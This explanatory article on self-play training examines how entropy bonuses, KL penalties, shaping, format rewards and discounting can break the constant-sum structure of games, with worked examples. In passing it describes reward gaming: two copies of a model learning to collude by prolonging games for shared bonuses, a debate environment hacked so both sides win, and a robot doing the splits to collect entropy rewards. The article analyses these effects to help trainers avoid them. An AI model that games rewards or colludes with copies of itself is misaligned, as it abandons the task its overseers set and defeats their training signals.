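# Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and shaping rewards in zero-sum self-play

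## Self-play, constant-sum rewards and the terms added to them

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how self-play was used to build superhuman programs for Go, chess and poker. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, which play tic-tac-toe, simplified poker or negotiation games in text. This training also improves their performance on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on three such games raised a small open model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

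In most of these games, one side wins what the other loses. But trainers often add bonuses for varied play or well-formed answers, and penalties for drifting away from an earlier model, to both sides' rewards. Some of these terms can benefit both sides at once, so the two copies of the model are no longer pure opponents. Training may then strengthen behavior that earns both copies a bonus and weaken behavior that wins games.

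### One model in two seats

A two-player game has two seats, the positions a player can occupy. In tic-tac-toe, seat 0 moves first and seat 1 moves second. A policy is the rule a program follows to assign a probability to every available action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and an action is either a whole reply or a single token, the word or word fragment the model produces at each step. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish.

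The return is what a seat collects over an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. Counted from the first step, G is the return of the whole episode. Counted from some later action it is the reward-to-go, the quantity that trainers use to credit that action. Games with a definite end allow γ = 1, so if the game engine gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and nothing before the end, a seat's return is simply this outcome reward.

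In SPIRAL one network, with one set of parameters θ, fills both seats, and the prompt states which seat it is playing. After a batch of episodes Liu and colleagues change θ in a direction that, for a single episode, looks like this:

The policy-gradient estimate from one game of self-play is R₀ · Σ ∇log π(y_t | s_t) over the turns of seat 0, plus R₁ · Σ ∇log π(y_t | s_t) over the turns of seat 1, with R₁ = −R₀.

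Here y_t is the reply on turn t, s_t is the state of the game on that turn, and ∇log π(y_t | s_t) is the change in parameters that makes the reply more likely. If seat 0 won, the update makes its replies more probable and those of seat 1 less probable, although the same network wrote them all. In practice, Liu and colleagues first subtract a running average of past returns for each game and seat, so that the advantage of moving first is not counted as skill.

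The two sums can be read as two separate learning problems. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system in which a language model writes new games for self-play, makes this explicit. Each seat in turn is the learner, and its opponent is a copy of the current model. The copy's moves count as part of the environment, and no gradient flows through the copy. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) points out that when the opponent's policy is fixed, the learner has an ordinary single-player problem. The copy is fixed only for the length of one update, after which it also takes on the new parameters and the learner faces a changed opponent.

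### Constant-sum and general-sum games

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, calls a two-player game constant-sum if the two payoffs add up to the same number c for every pair of actions, and zero-sum if c is 0. Its example is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. Seat 0 wins if the coins match, and seat 1 wins if they differ. In each cell, seat 0's payoff comes first.

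| Zero-sum | Seat 1: heads | Seat 1: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 0: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Seat 0: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0 instead, the two players' rewards in every cell add up to 1. This change gives neither player a reason to play differently.

| Constant-sum (total 1) | Seat 1: heads | Seat 1: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 0: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Seat 0: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

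Payoffs that sum to 1 are natural when the outcome is a probability. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), two models argue before a verifier. The first receives the probability p that the verifier accepts, and the second receives 1 − p.

In a general-sum game, the players' total payoff depends on how they play. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown first present in terms of network traffic. Two users each run either a correct program, which slows down when the line is congested, or a defective one, which does not. Each user's payoff is the negative of their delay in milliseconds.

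| General-sum | Seat 1: correct | Seat 1: defective |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 0: correct | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| Seat 0: defective | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The totals range from −2 to −6. The defective program gives a user the shorter delay whatever the other user does, yet both users would be better off in the top left cell than in the bottom right.

An online essay, *zero sum is a misnomer*, objects that adding two players' utilities is meaningless without further assumptions, because multiplying one player's payoffs by any positive number leaves the game unchanged. For example, doubling seat 1's payoffs in the second table makes the cells add up to 1 or 2, but the players are just as opposed as before. In self-play the trainer sets the payoffs, so their sum is at least well defined. Still, a sum that varies does not prove that the players share any interests, and a proper test also has to look at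 their best replies.

Constant-sum rewards matter here because they leave no outcome that is better for both seats than another. Any increase in seat 0's return lowers seat 1's by the same amount, both in single cells of the payoff matrix and on average over random play. Two copies of a model therefore have nothing to gain by helping each other, however well each can predict the other.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a safety proposal on this property. Two AI agents argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. An agent that can expose a lie in the other's argument wins by doing it, so it has no reason to let the lie pass. Irving and colleagues add that memory of past debates does not change optimal play, because there are no favours to return in a zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely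 may settle on cooperation. Irving and colleagues also warn that an agent could hack the debate environment so that the game stops being zero-sum and both sides win forever. An added reward term can move a game partway in that direction without any hacking, because the trainer has written a gain that both players share into the reward.

Most ways of filling in a two-player payoff table leave the players with some common interest, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), so a reward term added without regard to what the other player receives will usually make the game no longer constant-sum.

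*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses one parameter, λ, to change a negotiation game from zero-sum to non-zero-sum. Two players negotiate over books, hats and balls, which each values differently and in private, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If a deal is worth X to the first player and Y to the second, the first receives X + λY and the second Y + λX. The two rewards sum to (1 + λ)(X + Y), which is 0 for every deal when λ = −1 and otherwise depends on the deal. At λ = 0, where each player's reward counts only its own items, ten rounds of self-play raised the agreement rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 6.8% to 96.4% and its mean score from 0.4 to 5.8. Some of that gain was basic competence, since the untrained model invented items and botched its proposals, and agreements became more common at λ = −1 too. The mean score at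 λ = −1 was still zero after training, because the two players' rewards always cancel.

Li and colleagues define the training objective separately for each seat, because the return averaged over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero and so cannot serve as the objective. In Matching Pennies, if the model shows heads with probability p in seat 0 and q in seat 1, the expected return is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) for seat 0 and the negative of that for seat 1. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, these returns are 0.08 and −0.08. Their average is zero for every p and q, so its gradient is also zero. But seat 0 can increase its own return by raising p (the slope is 0.8), and seat 1 can increase its own by lowering q (the slope is −0.4). If each seat also receives a bonus, the average return equals the average bonus, so the two seats can improve their average return only by increasing the average bonus.

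### The terms trainers add

R₀ and R₁ are the two seats' outcome rewards, and B₀ and B₁ are everything training adds to them. If the outcome rewards add up to a constant c, the seats' returns add up to c + B₀ + B₁, so the game stays constant-sum if and only if B₀ + B₁ is constant. Trainers add these terms for several reasons.

**Entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

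H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy H is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. For the nine opening moves of tic-tac-toe, the maximum is about 2.2. Trainers add τH to the reward at each step, where τ is a weight, usually small. This is meant to stop the policy from settling on one action before it has tried the others enough, which *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) calls premature convergence. Policy-gradient updates, like those shown above, tend to reduce randomness unless something counteracts them, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. In language models, this leads to what *CE-GPPO* (2025) describes as entropy collapse, in which the outputs become more alike and performance suffers.

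**KL penalty.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy, often the model as it was before training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The KL divergence between a policy and a reference policy is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. A policy that chooses between two actions at 90 to 10, where the reference is even, has a divergence of about 0.37. Trainers subtract β times this quantity, where β is a weight. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that when a second model scores the answers, the penalty limits how far training can exploit that model's errors. An engine that counts wins correctly has no such errors, so in self-play the penalty mostly protects something else, such as language that people can follow. Liao and colleagues recall that earlier negotiating agents drifted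 away from such language, and that later work countered this by keeping agents close to models of human data. With language models, trainers estimate the divergence from the tokens the model samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) distinguishes between putting this estimate in the reward and putting it in the loss, which do not give the same training.

If the reference policy picks all n actions with equal probability, the KL divergence equals log n − H, where H is the entropy of the policy being trained. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty toward uniformly random play, apart from a constant.

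**Curiosity bonus.** In some games a beginner playing at random almost never reaches a reward, and then there is nothing to learn from. A curiosity bonus fills the gap by rewarding surprise, for instance with

β · ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖²

where ŝ_{t+1} is the next state as a separate network predicted it and s_{t+1} is the state that actually came. The bonus is large in unfamiliar positions and shrinks as the predictor improves.

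**Dense shaping.** Shaping rewards progress during the episode, such as a captured piece or damage to the opponent. Without it, a reward of ±1 on the last move has to do for every move before it, the good ones and the blunders alike. One much-used form, potential-based shaping, gives each step the change in a score Φ of the state,

γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

so that the payments cancel over an episode except for what the first and last states contribute.

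**Length and format rewards** apply to language models. A typical length penalty is −λ · max(0, L − L_max), where L is the reply's length in tokens, L_max is the permitted length, and λ is a weight unrelated to the λ above. A typical format reward is a fixed sum b for any reply from which the engine can read a legal move. Models can need such rewards. In the cooperative version of their negotiation game, Liao and colleagues found that untrained GPT-3.5 made errors in 56% of games, and that 22% of games ended early because it made five errors in a row. Trainers may also want to encourage reasoning before a move. Liu and colleagues found that without their per-seat averages, models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty traces.

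One model fills both seats, so both receive all of these terms, and the general formulas do not subtract from one seat what they add to the other. Both seats can therefore gain at once, by playing more randomly or by staying close to the reference. A sound game engine does not prevent this, even if its reward code sits in a fixed template, as in GAMESMITH, because the terms are added to the reward the engine gives. A seat can earn a reward for well-formed replies without its opponent's help, but a seat that earns a little for every turn it survives does better if the opponent leaves the game unfinished. So for each added term one has to ask whether both seats can raise it together, whether either needs the other's help to do so, and how much of the original contest is left if they do.

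## Testing whether an added term breaks the constant sum

The first step of the test is to add the two seats' full returns for an episode, U₀ and U₁. Each return includes the outcome reward and every added term at its actual weight, discounted if training uses a discount factor.

If the total is the same however the game goes, the game is constant-sum and the test is over. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives a reward that passes. It belongs to regularised Nash dynamics, a training method for very large games such as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Seat i receives

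R_i − η·log[π_i(a_i) / π_ref,i(a_i)] + η·log[π_j(a_j) / π_ref,j(a_j)]

where j is the opponent, a_i and a_j are the actions the seats chose, and η is a weight. Each seat pays for its own departure from the reference policy and collects what the opponent pays, so the added terms cancel. This is a KL penalty in opponent-subtracted form. An ordinary KL penalty lacks the last term, and the total then falls, on average, as either seat drifts from its reference.

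Doing this sum on the formulas is safer than doing it on a training log. The logged total can stay constant for thousands of steps because every game so far has run to about the same length, then start to vary once the model learns to lengthen or shorten its games.

### Terms that only the seat itself can change

A total that varies does not yet give the seats a reason to help each other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, show this with a contest. Two players compete for a prize worth v. Player i wins it with a probability p_i that depends on both players' efforts, and pays a cost c_i for its own effort. The payoffs add up to v minus both costs, so the total varies. Now subtract half the prize from each payoff and add the opponent's cost:

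(p_i − ½)·v − c_i + c_j

These payoffs sum to zero, but neither player has a reason to change its play, because the amounts just added do not depend on what that player does.

Games related in this way are strategically equivalent. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) defines this relation as one in which each player's payoffs in the two games differ only by an amount h_i(a_j) that depends on the opponent's action. Each player then has the same best replies in both games, so the games have the same Nash equilibria, which are the pairs of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

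The same argument covers any own-policy term, one whose value depends only on the policy of the seat that receives it. If B₀ and B₁ are both own-policy terms, the returns R₀ + B₀ − B₁ and R₁ + B₁ − B₀ add up to c and have the same best replies as R₀ + B₀ and R₁ + B₁, so the trainer does not have to carry out the subtraction.

Matching Pennies with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 shows how this works. Entropy belongs to a whole policy and not to a single action, so the thing each seat chooses here is a probability: p for heads in seat 0, q for heads in seat 1. (Hwang and Rey-Bellet's results allow such continuous choices.) With H(p) for the entropy of a coin that shows heads with probability p, the returns are

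U₀ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) + 0.1·H(p)

U₁ = −(2p − 1)(2q − 1) + 0.1·H(q)

| p | q | Seat 0's return | Seat 1's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.147 | −0.019 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.139 |

The total depends on how the seats play and peaks at 0.139, when both play uniformly at random. So the game fails the sum test. But seat 0 cannot touch H(q), and seat 1 cannot touch H(p). Setting the slope of U₀ in p to zero gives seat 0's best reply,

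p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(2q − 1)))

which is above ½ when q is above ½ and below it when q is below. Seat 1's best reply leans the opposite way from p. Only p = q = ½ satisfies both, and that is also the equilibrium without the bonus.

The bonus doesn't move the equilibrium here because uniform play happens to be best for both the contest and the bonus. In a lopsided version, where seat 0 gets three points instead of one when both players choose heads, the equilibrium without a bonus is p = q = 1/3. The same bonus moves it to about p = 0.346 and q = 0.323. The game with the bonus is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, but one slightly different from the game the trainer started with.

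*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit on this shift for one-round games in which each player's payoff is reduced by λ times the KL divergence of its policy from a fixed reference. If the original game is zero-sum and has two players, the paper's algorithm converges to policies where neither player could gain more than λ·log(1/m) in the original payoffs by switching to another policy, where m is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any action. (If the players have different weights or references, the larger of the two values applies.) An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward uniform play, so with two actions and a weight of 0.1 the limit is 0.069. In the lopsided game, either player could gain at most about 0.024. The limit is much looser when the reference nearly rules out an action.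 With m = 0.001 and the same weight, it is 0.69, which is large in a game played for ±1.

### What strategic equivalence leaves open

Equivalent games have the same best replies, but they can differ in whether both players would be better off somewhere else. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an awkward example. In the network version above, the defective program saves its user one millisecond whatever the other user runs, and costs the other user three. Each payoff is therefore a part that depends on one's own choice plus a part that depends on the other's. Replace the second part and the result is a zero-sum game with the same best replies:

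| Equivalent zero-sum game | Seat 1: correct | Seat 1: defective |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 0: correct | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Seat 0: defective | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

So the standard example of a game with room for cooperation is strategically equivalent to a game with none. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates out the part of each payoff that a player's own choice cannot affect and calls it the nonstrategic component. This component does not affect the equilibria. It matters mainly for Pareto optimality, meaning whether some other outcome would be better for one player and worse for nobody. It can also change the payoff a player can guarantee. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, adding −1, 1 and 1 to a player's payoffs, according to which of three actions the opponent picks, raises this guarantee from 28 to 29 without changing the equilibrium strategies.

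The contest for a prize has this gap as well. If both players cut their efforts in step, each keeps the same chance of winning and saves money. Their costs are own-policy terms, so the own-policy test does not rule out a bargain that benefits both. The test guarantees only that a learner that treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed has no reason to move toward the bargain. Whether a self-play update treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed depends on how the trainer computes the update.

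### Games of several moves

In a game of one move each, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty is plainly an own-policy term. Over several moves it usually is not. A seat collects its bonus in the states it reaches, and the opponent has a hand in which states those are. With an entropy bonus of weight τ and no discounting, seat 0's expected total is

B₀ = τ · Σ_s P(s | π₀, π₁) · H(π₀(·|s))

Seat 0 alone controls the entropy H in each state. The probability P of reaching that state is the product of the probabilities of chance events, seat 0's earlier moves and seat 1's earlier moves. Seat 1 can therefore raise or lower B₀ even if seat 0's policy stays fixed, for instance by steering the game toward positions with many playable moves.

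The two cases have names in work on imperfect-information games, in which players do not see everything. A dilated regulariser weights the penalty in each state only by the player's own probability of making the moves that lead there, so it remains an own-policy term over any number of moves. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, introduce a "bidilated" regulariser, which depends on both players' policies. Ordinary self-play produces a bidilated sum, because a sampled game adds a bonus only in the states it visits. Sampling whole games is also hard to avoid. For Stratego, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar put the game tree at about 10^535 nodes. One common alternative to sampling single games would have to visit more than 10^200 decision points per iteration, compared with at most 4,000 for one sampled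 game.

A format reward shows the same failure with smaller numbers. Suppose each seat earns 0.1 for every reply that contains a legal move, and both always comply. In a game where each seat moves once, each gets 0.1 and the total never changes. Tic-tac-toe can end on the fifth move, with 0.3 for seat 0 and 0.2 for seat 1, or on the ninth, with 0.5 and 0.4. If seat 0 passes up a win on the fifth move and the game runs to the ninth, both bonuses rise by 0.2, though neither seat's replies are any better formed.

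Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar keep their game zero-sum by putting the two regularisers into one expression with opposite signs, which one player maximises and the other minimises. The players' payoffs therefore still add up to a constant. In a single-move game, subtracting the opponent's bonus would not change best replies. Here it does, because a player can gain by steering the opponent into states where the opponent's bonus is small.

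A simple way to check an own-policy term is to freeze one seat's policy, play it against several different opponents and record the average of its added term. If the average changes with the opponent, the own-policy argument does not apply.

### Harmless, one-sided and shared terms

The tests sort added terms by what a seat's moves do to the two bonuses, its own and its opponent's.

| Result | What the test finds | Example |
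|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The total is constant, or neither seat can change the other's term | An entropy bonus in Matching Pennies |
| One-sided | A seat can change the other's term but is not paid for doing so | A length penalty on the seat that answers questions, when the other seat sets them |
| Shared | Each seat has moves that raise both terms | A small payment to both seats for every turn played |

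A harmless term gives the players no shared interest, but it can still make the model play worse. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh et al., 2020) discusses games in which a single number t measures a policy's skill, so that policy x earns t(x) − t(y) against policy y. Self-play in such a game increases t. With an added bonus B that depends only on a player's own policy, self-play increases t + B instead, so the model will give up skill whenever doing so raises B by more than it lowers t.

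In the one-sided example, easy questions let the answering seat write less and so receive a smaller penalty. The total rises, but none of the gain goes to the seat that chose the questions, so an update based on that seat's own return doesn't push it toward easy ones. This depends on the seats being unable to reciprocate within the episode. If they take turns setting questions, each can learn to set easy questions for an opponent that did the same for it. Setting easy questions then raises a seat's own return, and the term becomes shared.

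With a shared term, a player that prolongs the game earns a reward for each extra turn, and so does its opponent. Both gain without having to trade favours, so the term shifts both players' best replies toward longer games.

### What shared parameters do

In self-play one set of parameters produces both seats' moves, so it matters how the two returns combine in the update. Any pair of returns splits into a shared part S, half their sum, and an opposed part D, half their difference:

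U₀ = S + D and U₁ = S − D

Game theorists also use this split for other purposes. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes it as dividing a game into a team game, in which both players always receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. The coco value (short for cooperative-competitive) combines the best payoff available in the team game with the value of the zero-sum game, assuming one player can pay the other afterwards. The difference between the best available S and S at the equilibrium is how much the seats could gain, on average, by working together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, S is −1 at best and −3 at the equilibrium, a difference of 2. In Matching Pennies with the entropy bonus, the difference is zero.

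Let G₀ be the sum of ∇log π(y_t | s_t) over seat 0's turns, and G₁ the same sum over seat 1's turns. The policy-gradient estimate from one game is then

U₀·G₀ + U₁·G₁ = S·(G₀ + G₁) + D·(G₀ − G₁)

G₀ + G₁ is the gradient of the log-probability of all the moves in the game, from both seats. Averaged over games, S·(G₀ + G₁) is therefore the full gradient of expected S, the same gradient a trainer would compute for a single agent that played both seats and was trained only to increase S. D enters with a plus sign for seat 0's moves and a minus sign for seat 1's, so the two seats are trained to push D in opposite directions.

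Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, prove the corresponding result for separate agents that receive identical payoffs. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each agent's parameters appear in only one term. If every agent follows its own gradient, without communicating, sharing a plan or knowing what the others chose, the updates match those of a single central learner at every step.

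Such a learner reaches only a local optimum. In an example that Peshkin and colleagues take from earlier work, one agent picks between a safe branch worth 5 to both and a risky branch worth 10 if the two then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Training can get stuck on the safe branch while the second agent acts almost at random, because the risky branch is the worse choice until the second agent stops acting that way. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that when players with a common payoff share a strategy, every local optimum is at least a Nash equilibrium, so no player could raise the payoff by changing alone. Two copies of a model may therefore miss a shared bonus that takes careful coordination, but a bonus for longer games takes very little coordination.

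The model does not always end up maximising S, because D also contains part of the bonuses. Seat 1's added term B₁ enters S as +½B₁ and D as −½B₁. On seat 0's moves these two terms cancel, so the update never credits seat 0 with anything that seat 1 earned. Vadori and colleagues prove more generally that the shared-parameter gradient is, on average, a step that improves the return of one randomly chosen seat while all the others stay fixed on the current policy.

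The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a numerical example of the cancellation. If the model runs the correct program with probability p in both seats, expected S is 2p − 3, so the shared part pushes p up with a slope of 2. The opposed part pushes p down with a slope of 4, which makes the net slope −2. The model therefore learns to defect in self-play, as the equivalent zero-sum game predicts.

Differentiating one seat's return through both copies would give the opposite result. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) shows that in symmetric games this amounts to self-play with reward-sharing, in which each seat also receives the other's reward. Only the shared part remains, the slope is +2, and the model learns to cooperate. Own-policy and one-sided terms are safe because the usual update stops the gradient at the opponent's moves.

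The protection disappears when a term gives both seats the same amount in every game. Then B₀ = B₁ = B, D contains only the outcome, and the whole gradient of expected B acts on both seats' moves with nothing in the added terms to cancel it. Most shared terms fall in between. In the tic-tac-toe example, the two bonuses differ whenever seat 0 makes the last move, but an extra pair of moves adds the same amount to each.

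Giving the added term a small weight does not guarantee protection either. At a mixed equilibrium, such as the one in Matching Pennies, the game's reward gives neither player an average incentive to change its policy, because each is already indifferent between its actions. Nothing in that reward opposes a shared bonus until the bonus has moved the model some distance from equilibrium, though a smaller weight makes that distance smaller. If one action is clearly better, the bonus has to outweigh a definite loss from the start.

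This derivation makes three assumptions.

- Every move receives the seat's full return. Using the reward-to-go instead, as Vadori and colleagues do, leaves the average update the same, because a move cannot affect rewards that came before it. Crediting a move only with the bonus from its own turn does change the update, since a seat then earns nothing for prolonging the game.
- The trainer does not rescale the returns. If each seat's returns are divided by their own standard deviation, for example, S no longer has the same weight in both sums.
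- The added terms do not contain the policy itself. Entropy and KL terms do, so expected S also changes directly with the parameters, and an update that treats the bonus as a plain number can miss that effect.

### Discounting

Discounting can break the constant sum even without an added bonus. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, the two players' undiscounted returns always add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, they add up to γ^T for a game of T moves, which is 0.904 after 10 moves and 0.605 after 50. The average return across the two seats is therefore 0.452 in a ten-move game and 0.302 in a fifty-move game, whoever wins.

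The effect arises because a reward of 1 or 0 equals half of a ±1 reward plus ½. In an undiscounted game the extra ½ is a constant and changes nothing, but in a discounted game both seats receive it at the end, when it is worth ½·γ^T, so it rewards both for finishing early. This bonus is small compared with the value of winning. Finishing at move 10 instead of move 50 is worth 0.150 per seat, while winning instead of losing a ten-move game is worth 0.904. The bonus also removes a losing seat's reason to hold out, because with rewards of 1 and 0 a seat that is bound to lose gets 0 whenever the game ends.

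With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the discounted returns are γ^T and −γ^T, which sum to zero for any game length T. The winner prefers a quick win, and the loser prefers a slow defeat by the same amount. With γ = 0.99, for example, losing after 50 steps returns −0.605, while losing after 10 returns −0.904. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) similarly defines its discounted games with a single stream of rewards between 0 and 1, which one player tries to maximise and the other to minimise. The second player in effect receives −r at each step rather than 1 − r, so the game stays zero-sum.

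The cancellation also requires both seats' returns to be discounted over the same time steps. If each seat's return is discounted by that seat's own turns, a game that ends on seat 0's fifth move may apply γ⁴ to one return and γ³ to the other. With γ = 0.99, these factors differ by about 0.01, so the total is not exactly zero.

### Why a baseline does not help

Many trainers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the seat's usual return, before they update the model. The result is the advantage, the amount by which an episode beat expectations. Since each seat's advantages average roughly zero, it is tempting to think that the baseline has taken out the shared bonus. It has not. For a baseline b that does not depend on the seat's actions, the average contribution to the update on any turn is

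b · Σ_y π(y|s)·∇log π(y|s) = b · ∇Σ_y π(y|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average where it was. The baseline of Li and colleagues, which mixes the returns of other episodes in the batch with a forecast fitted to earlier batches, has the same property.

Suppose each seat usually collects 0.3 in bonuses and the games end in draws. In one unusually long draw, each seat collects 0.5. With per-seat baselines of 0.3, both advantages are +0.2, and the update makes both seats' moves more likely. Subtracting the baselines cancels the usual bonus, but both seats are still rewarded for any increase above it.

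In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues update each seat's running average with the current return before subtracting it from that return, so the baseline depends slightly on the actions it is used to evaluate. If b is the old average and α the decay rate, the advantage is α·(R − b), which is the ordinary advantage multiplied by a constant. By contrast, subtracting the opponent's bonus from the same episode can change which moves are worth making, because that bonus can depend on what the seat itself did.

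## Putting the term in the reward or in the loss

A trainer can add the same entropy or KL term to either the reward or the loss, with different effects. A reward is a plain number, and the update uses it only to make the actions that came before it more or less likely. The optimiser differentiates a loss term directly in each state the game reached, so the term changes only the player's choice in that state. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that trainers of language models commonly put the KL penalty in the reward.

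In self-play, whether the term is in the reward or in the loss determines whether a player learns to bring about later states with larger bonuses or smaller penalties. For example, the player might prolong a game to collect more bonuses or end it early to avoid penalties.

### Entropy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts entropy in the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) made this approach popular with an algorithm of the same name, SAC for short. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) gives the reward-to-go that results. With τ for the weight, it is

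G_t = Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) · [r_i − τ·log π(a_i|s_i)]

A policy's entropy at a state is the average of −log π(a|s) over its own actions, so this sum includes the policy's entropy at every later state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which much language-model training builds on, usually puts the entropy in the loss instead, as a separate term for each state in the batch.

Write H_t for the entropy of the policy in state s_t, and g_t for ∇log π(a_t|s_t). Without discounting, the entropy term contributes the following to the average update:

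In the loss: τ · Σ_t ∇H_t

In the reward: τ · Σ_t [∇H_t + g_t · (H_{t+1} + H_{t+2} + …)]

An entropy bonus makes the policy more random in the states it already visits, whether the bonus is in the reward or in the loss. Putting it in the reward also makes an action more likely if high-entropy states tend to follow it.

Computing H_t exactly and adding it to the reward at step t loses the ∇H_t term. H_t is the same whichever action the seat takes at that step, so it averages out of that step's update, as a baseline does. The only remaining effect is to steer earlier actions toward states where the policy has high entropy. Adding −log π(a_t|s_t) instead keeps the ∇H_t term, because its value depends on the action.

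Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, compared the two placements experimentally. They call the loss version an entropy cost and the reward version an entropy reward. SAC uses both. Their SACLite variant keeps only the cost, and their SACZero variant keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward.

The paper's simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. A random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, which at a weight of 0.2 adds 0.14 to the reward per step. The net reward is then 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 per step, so the agent does best by never reaching the right end. With the weight fixed, SAC made hardly any progress, while SACLite and SACZero both learned to reach the end.

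The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot that earned up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 for falling over. After about a million training steps with SAC, the robot was doing the splits, which kept it from falling and let it collect entropy bonuses until the time limit. The entropy weight had decayed by about step 1.2 million, but the robot was still doing the splits at step 2 million. With SACLite and SACZero, it soon stopped doing them.

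The damage depends on whether the agent can change how long the bonus lasts. When Yu and colleagues removed the end point from the chain, so that every episode ran for 50 steps, all three methods did equally well. They also found little difference on four standard locomotion tasks. In games, however, the bonuses stop when the game ends. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) makes this explicit by defining the entropy of the terminal state as zero.

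More recent work on Atari games supports the same conclusion. Standard SAC uses entropy in training both its actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates the return. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) identify the coupling between the two entropy terms as the main reason discrete-action SAC performs poorly on Atari. Separating the terms improved its performance significantly.

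### KL penalties over a sequence of tokens

For language models, the same distinction is called sequence-level versus token-level KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares the two gradients. Let ρ_n be the log-ratio log[π(y_n)/π_ref(y_n)] for the n-th token of a reply, given the tokens before it, and let g_n be the gradient of that token's log-probability.

Sequence-level KL treats the whole reply as a single choice. Its gradient is the average of the reply's total log-ratio times the gradient of the reply's log-probability:

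(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_L) · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_L)

Multiplying this out gives one product ρ_m·g_n for every pair of tokens. If m comes before n, the product averages zero, because a token cannot change the log-ratio of a token already written. The remaining products give the first line below. Token-level KL, which takes the divergence separately at each position and puts it in the loss, keeps only the products with m = n:

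Sequence-level: Σ_n (ρ_n + ρ_{n+1} + … + ρ_L) · g_n

Token-level: Σ_n ρ_n · g_n

Training subtracts β times either a token-level or a sequence-level penalty. Suppose a three-token reply has log-ratios of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The token-level penalty for each token is its own log-ratio. The sequence-level penalty adds the log-ratios of all later tokens, giving 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so most of the first token's penalty comes from the tokens after it.

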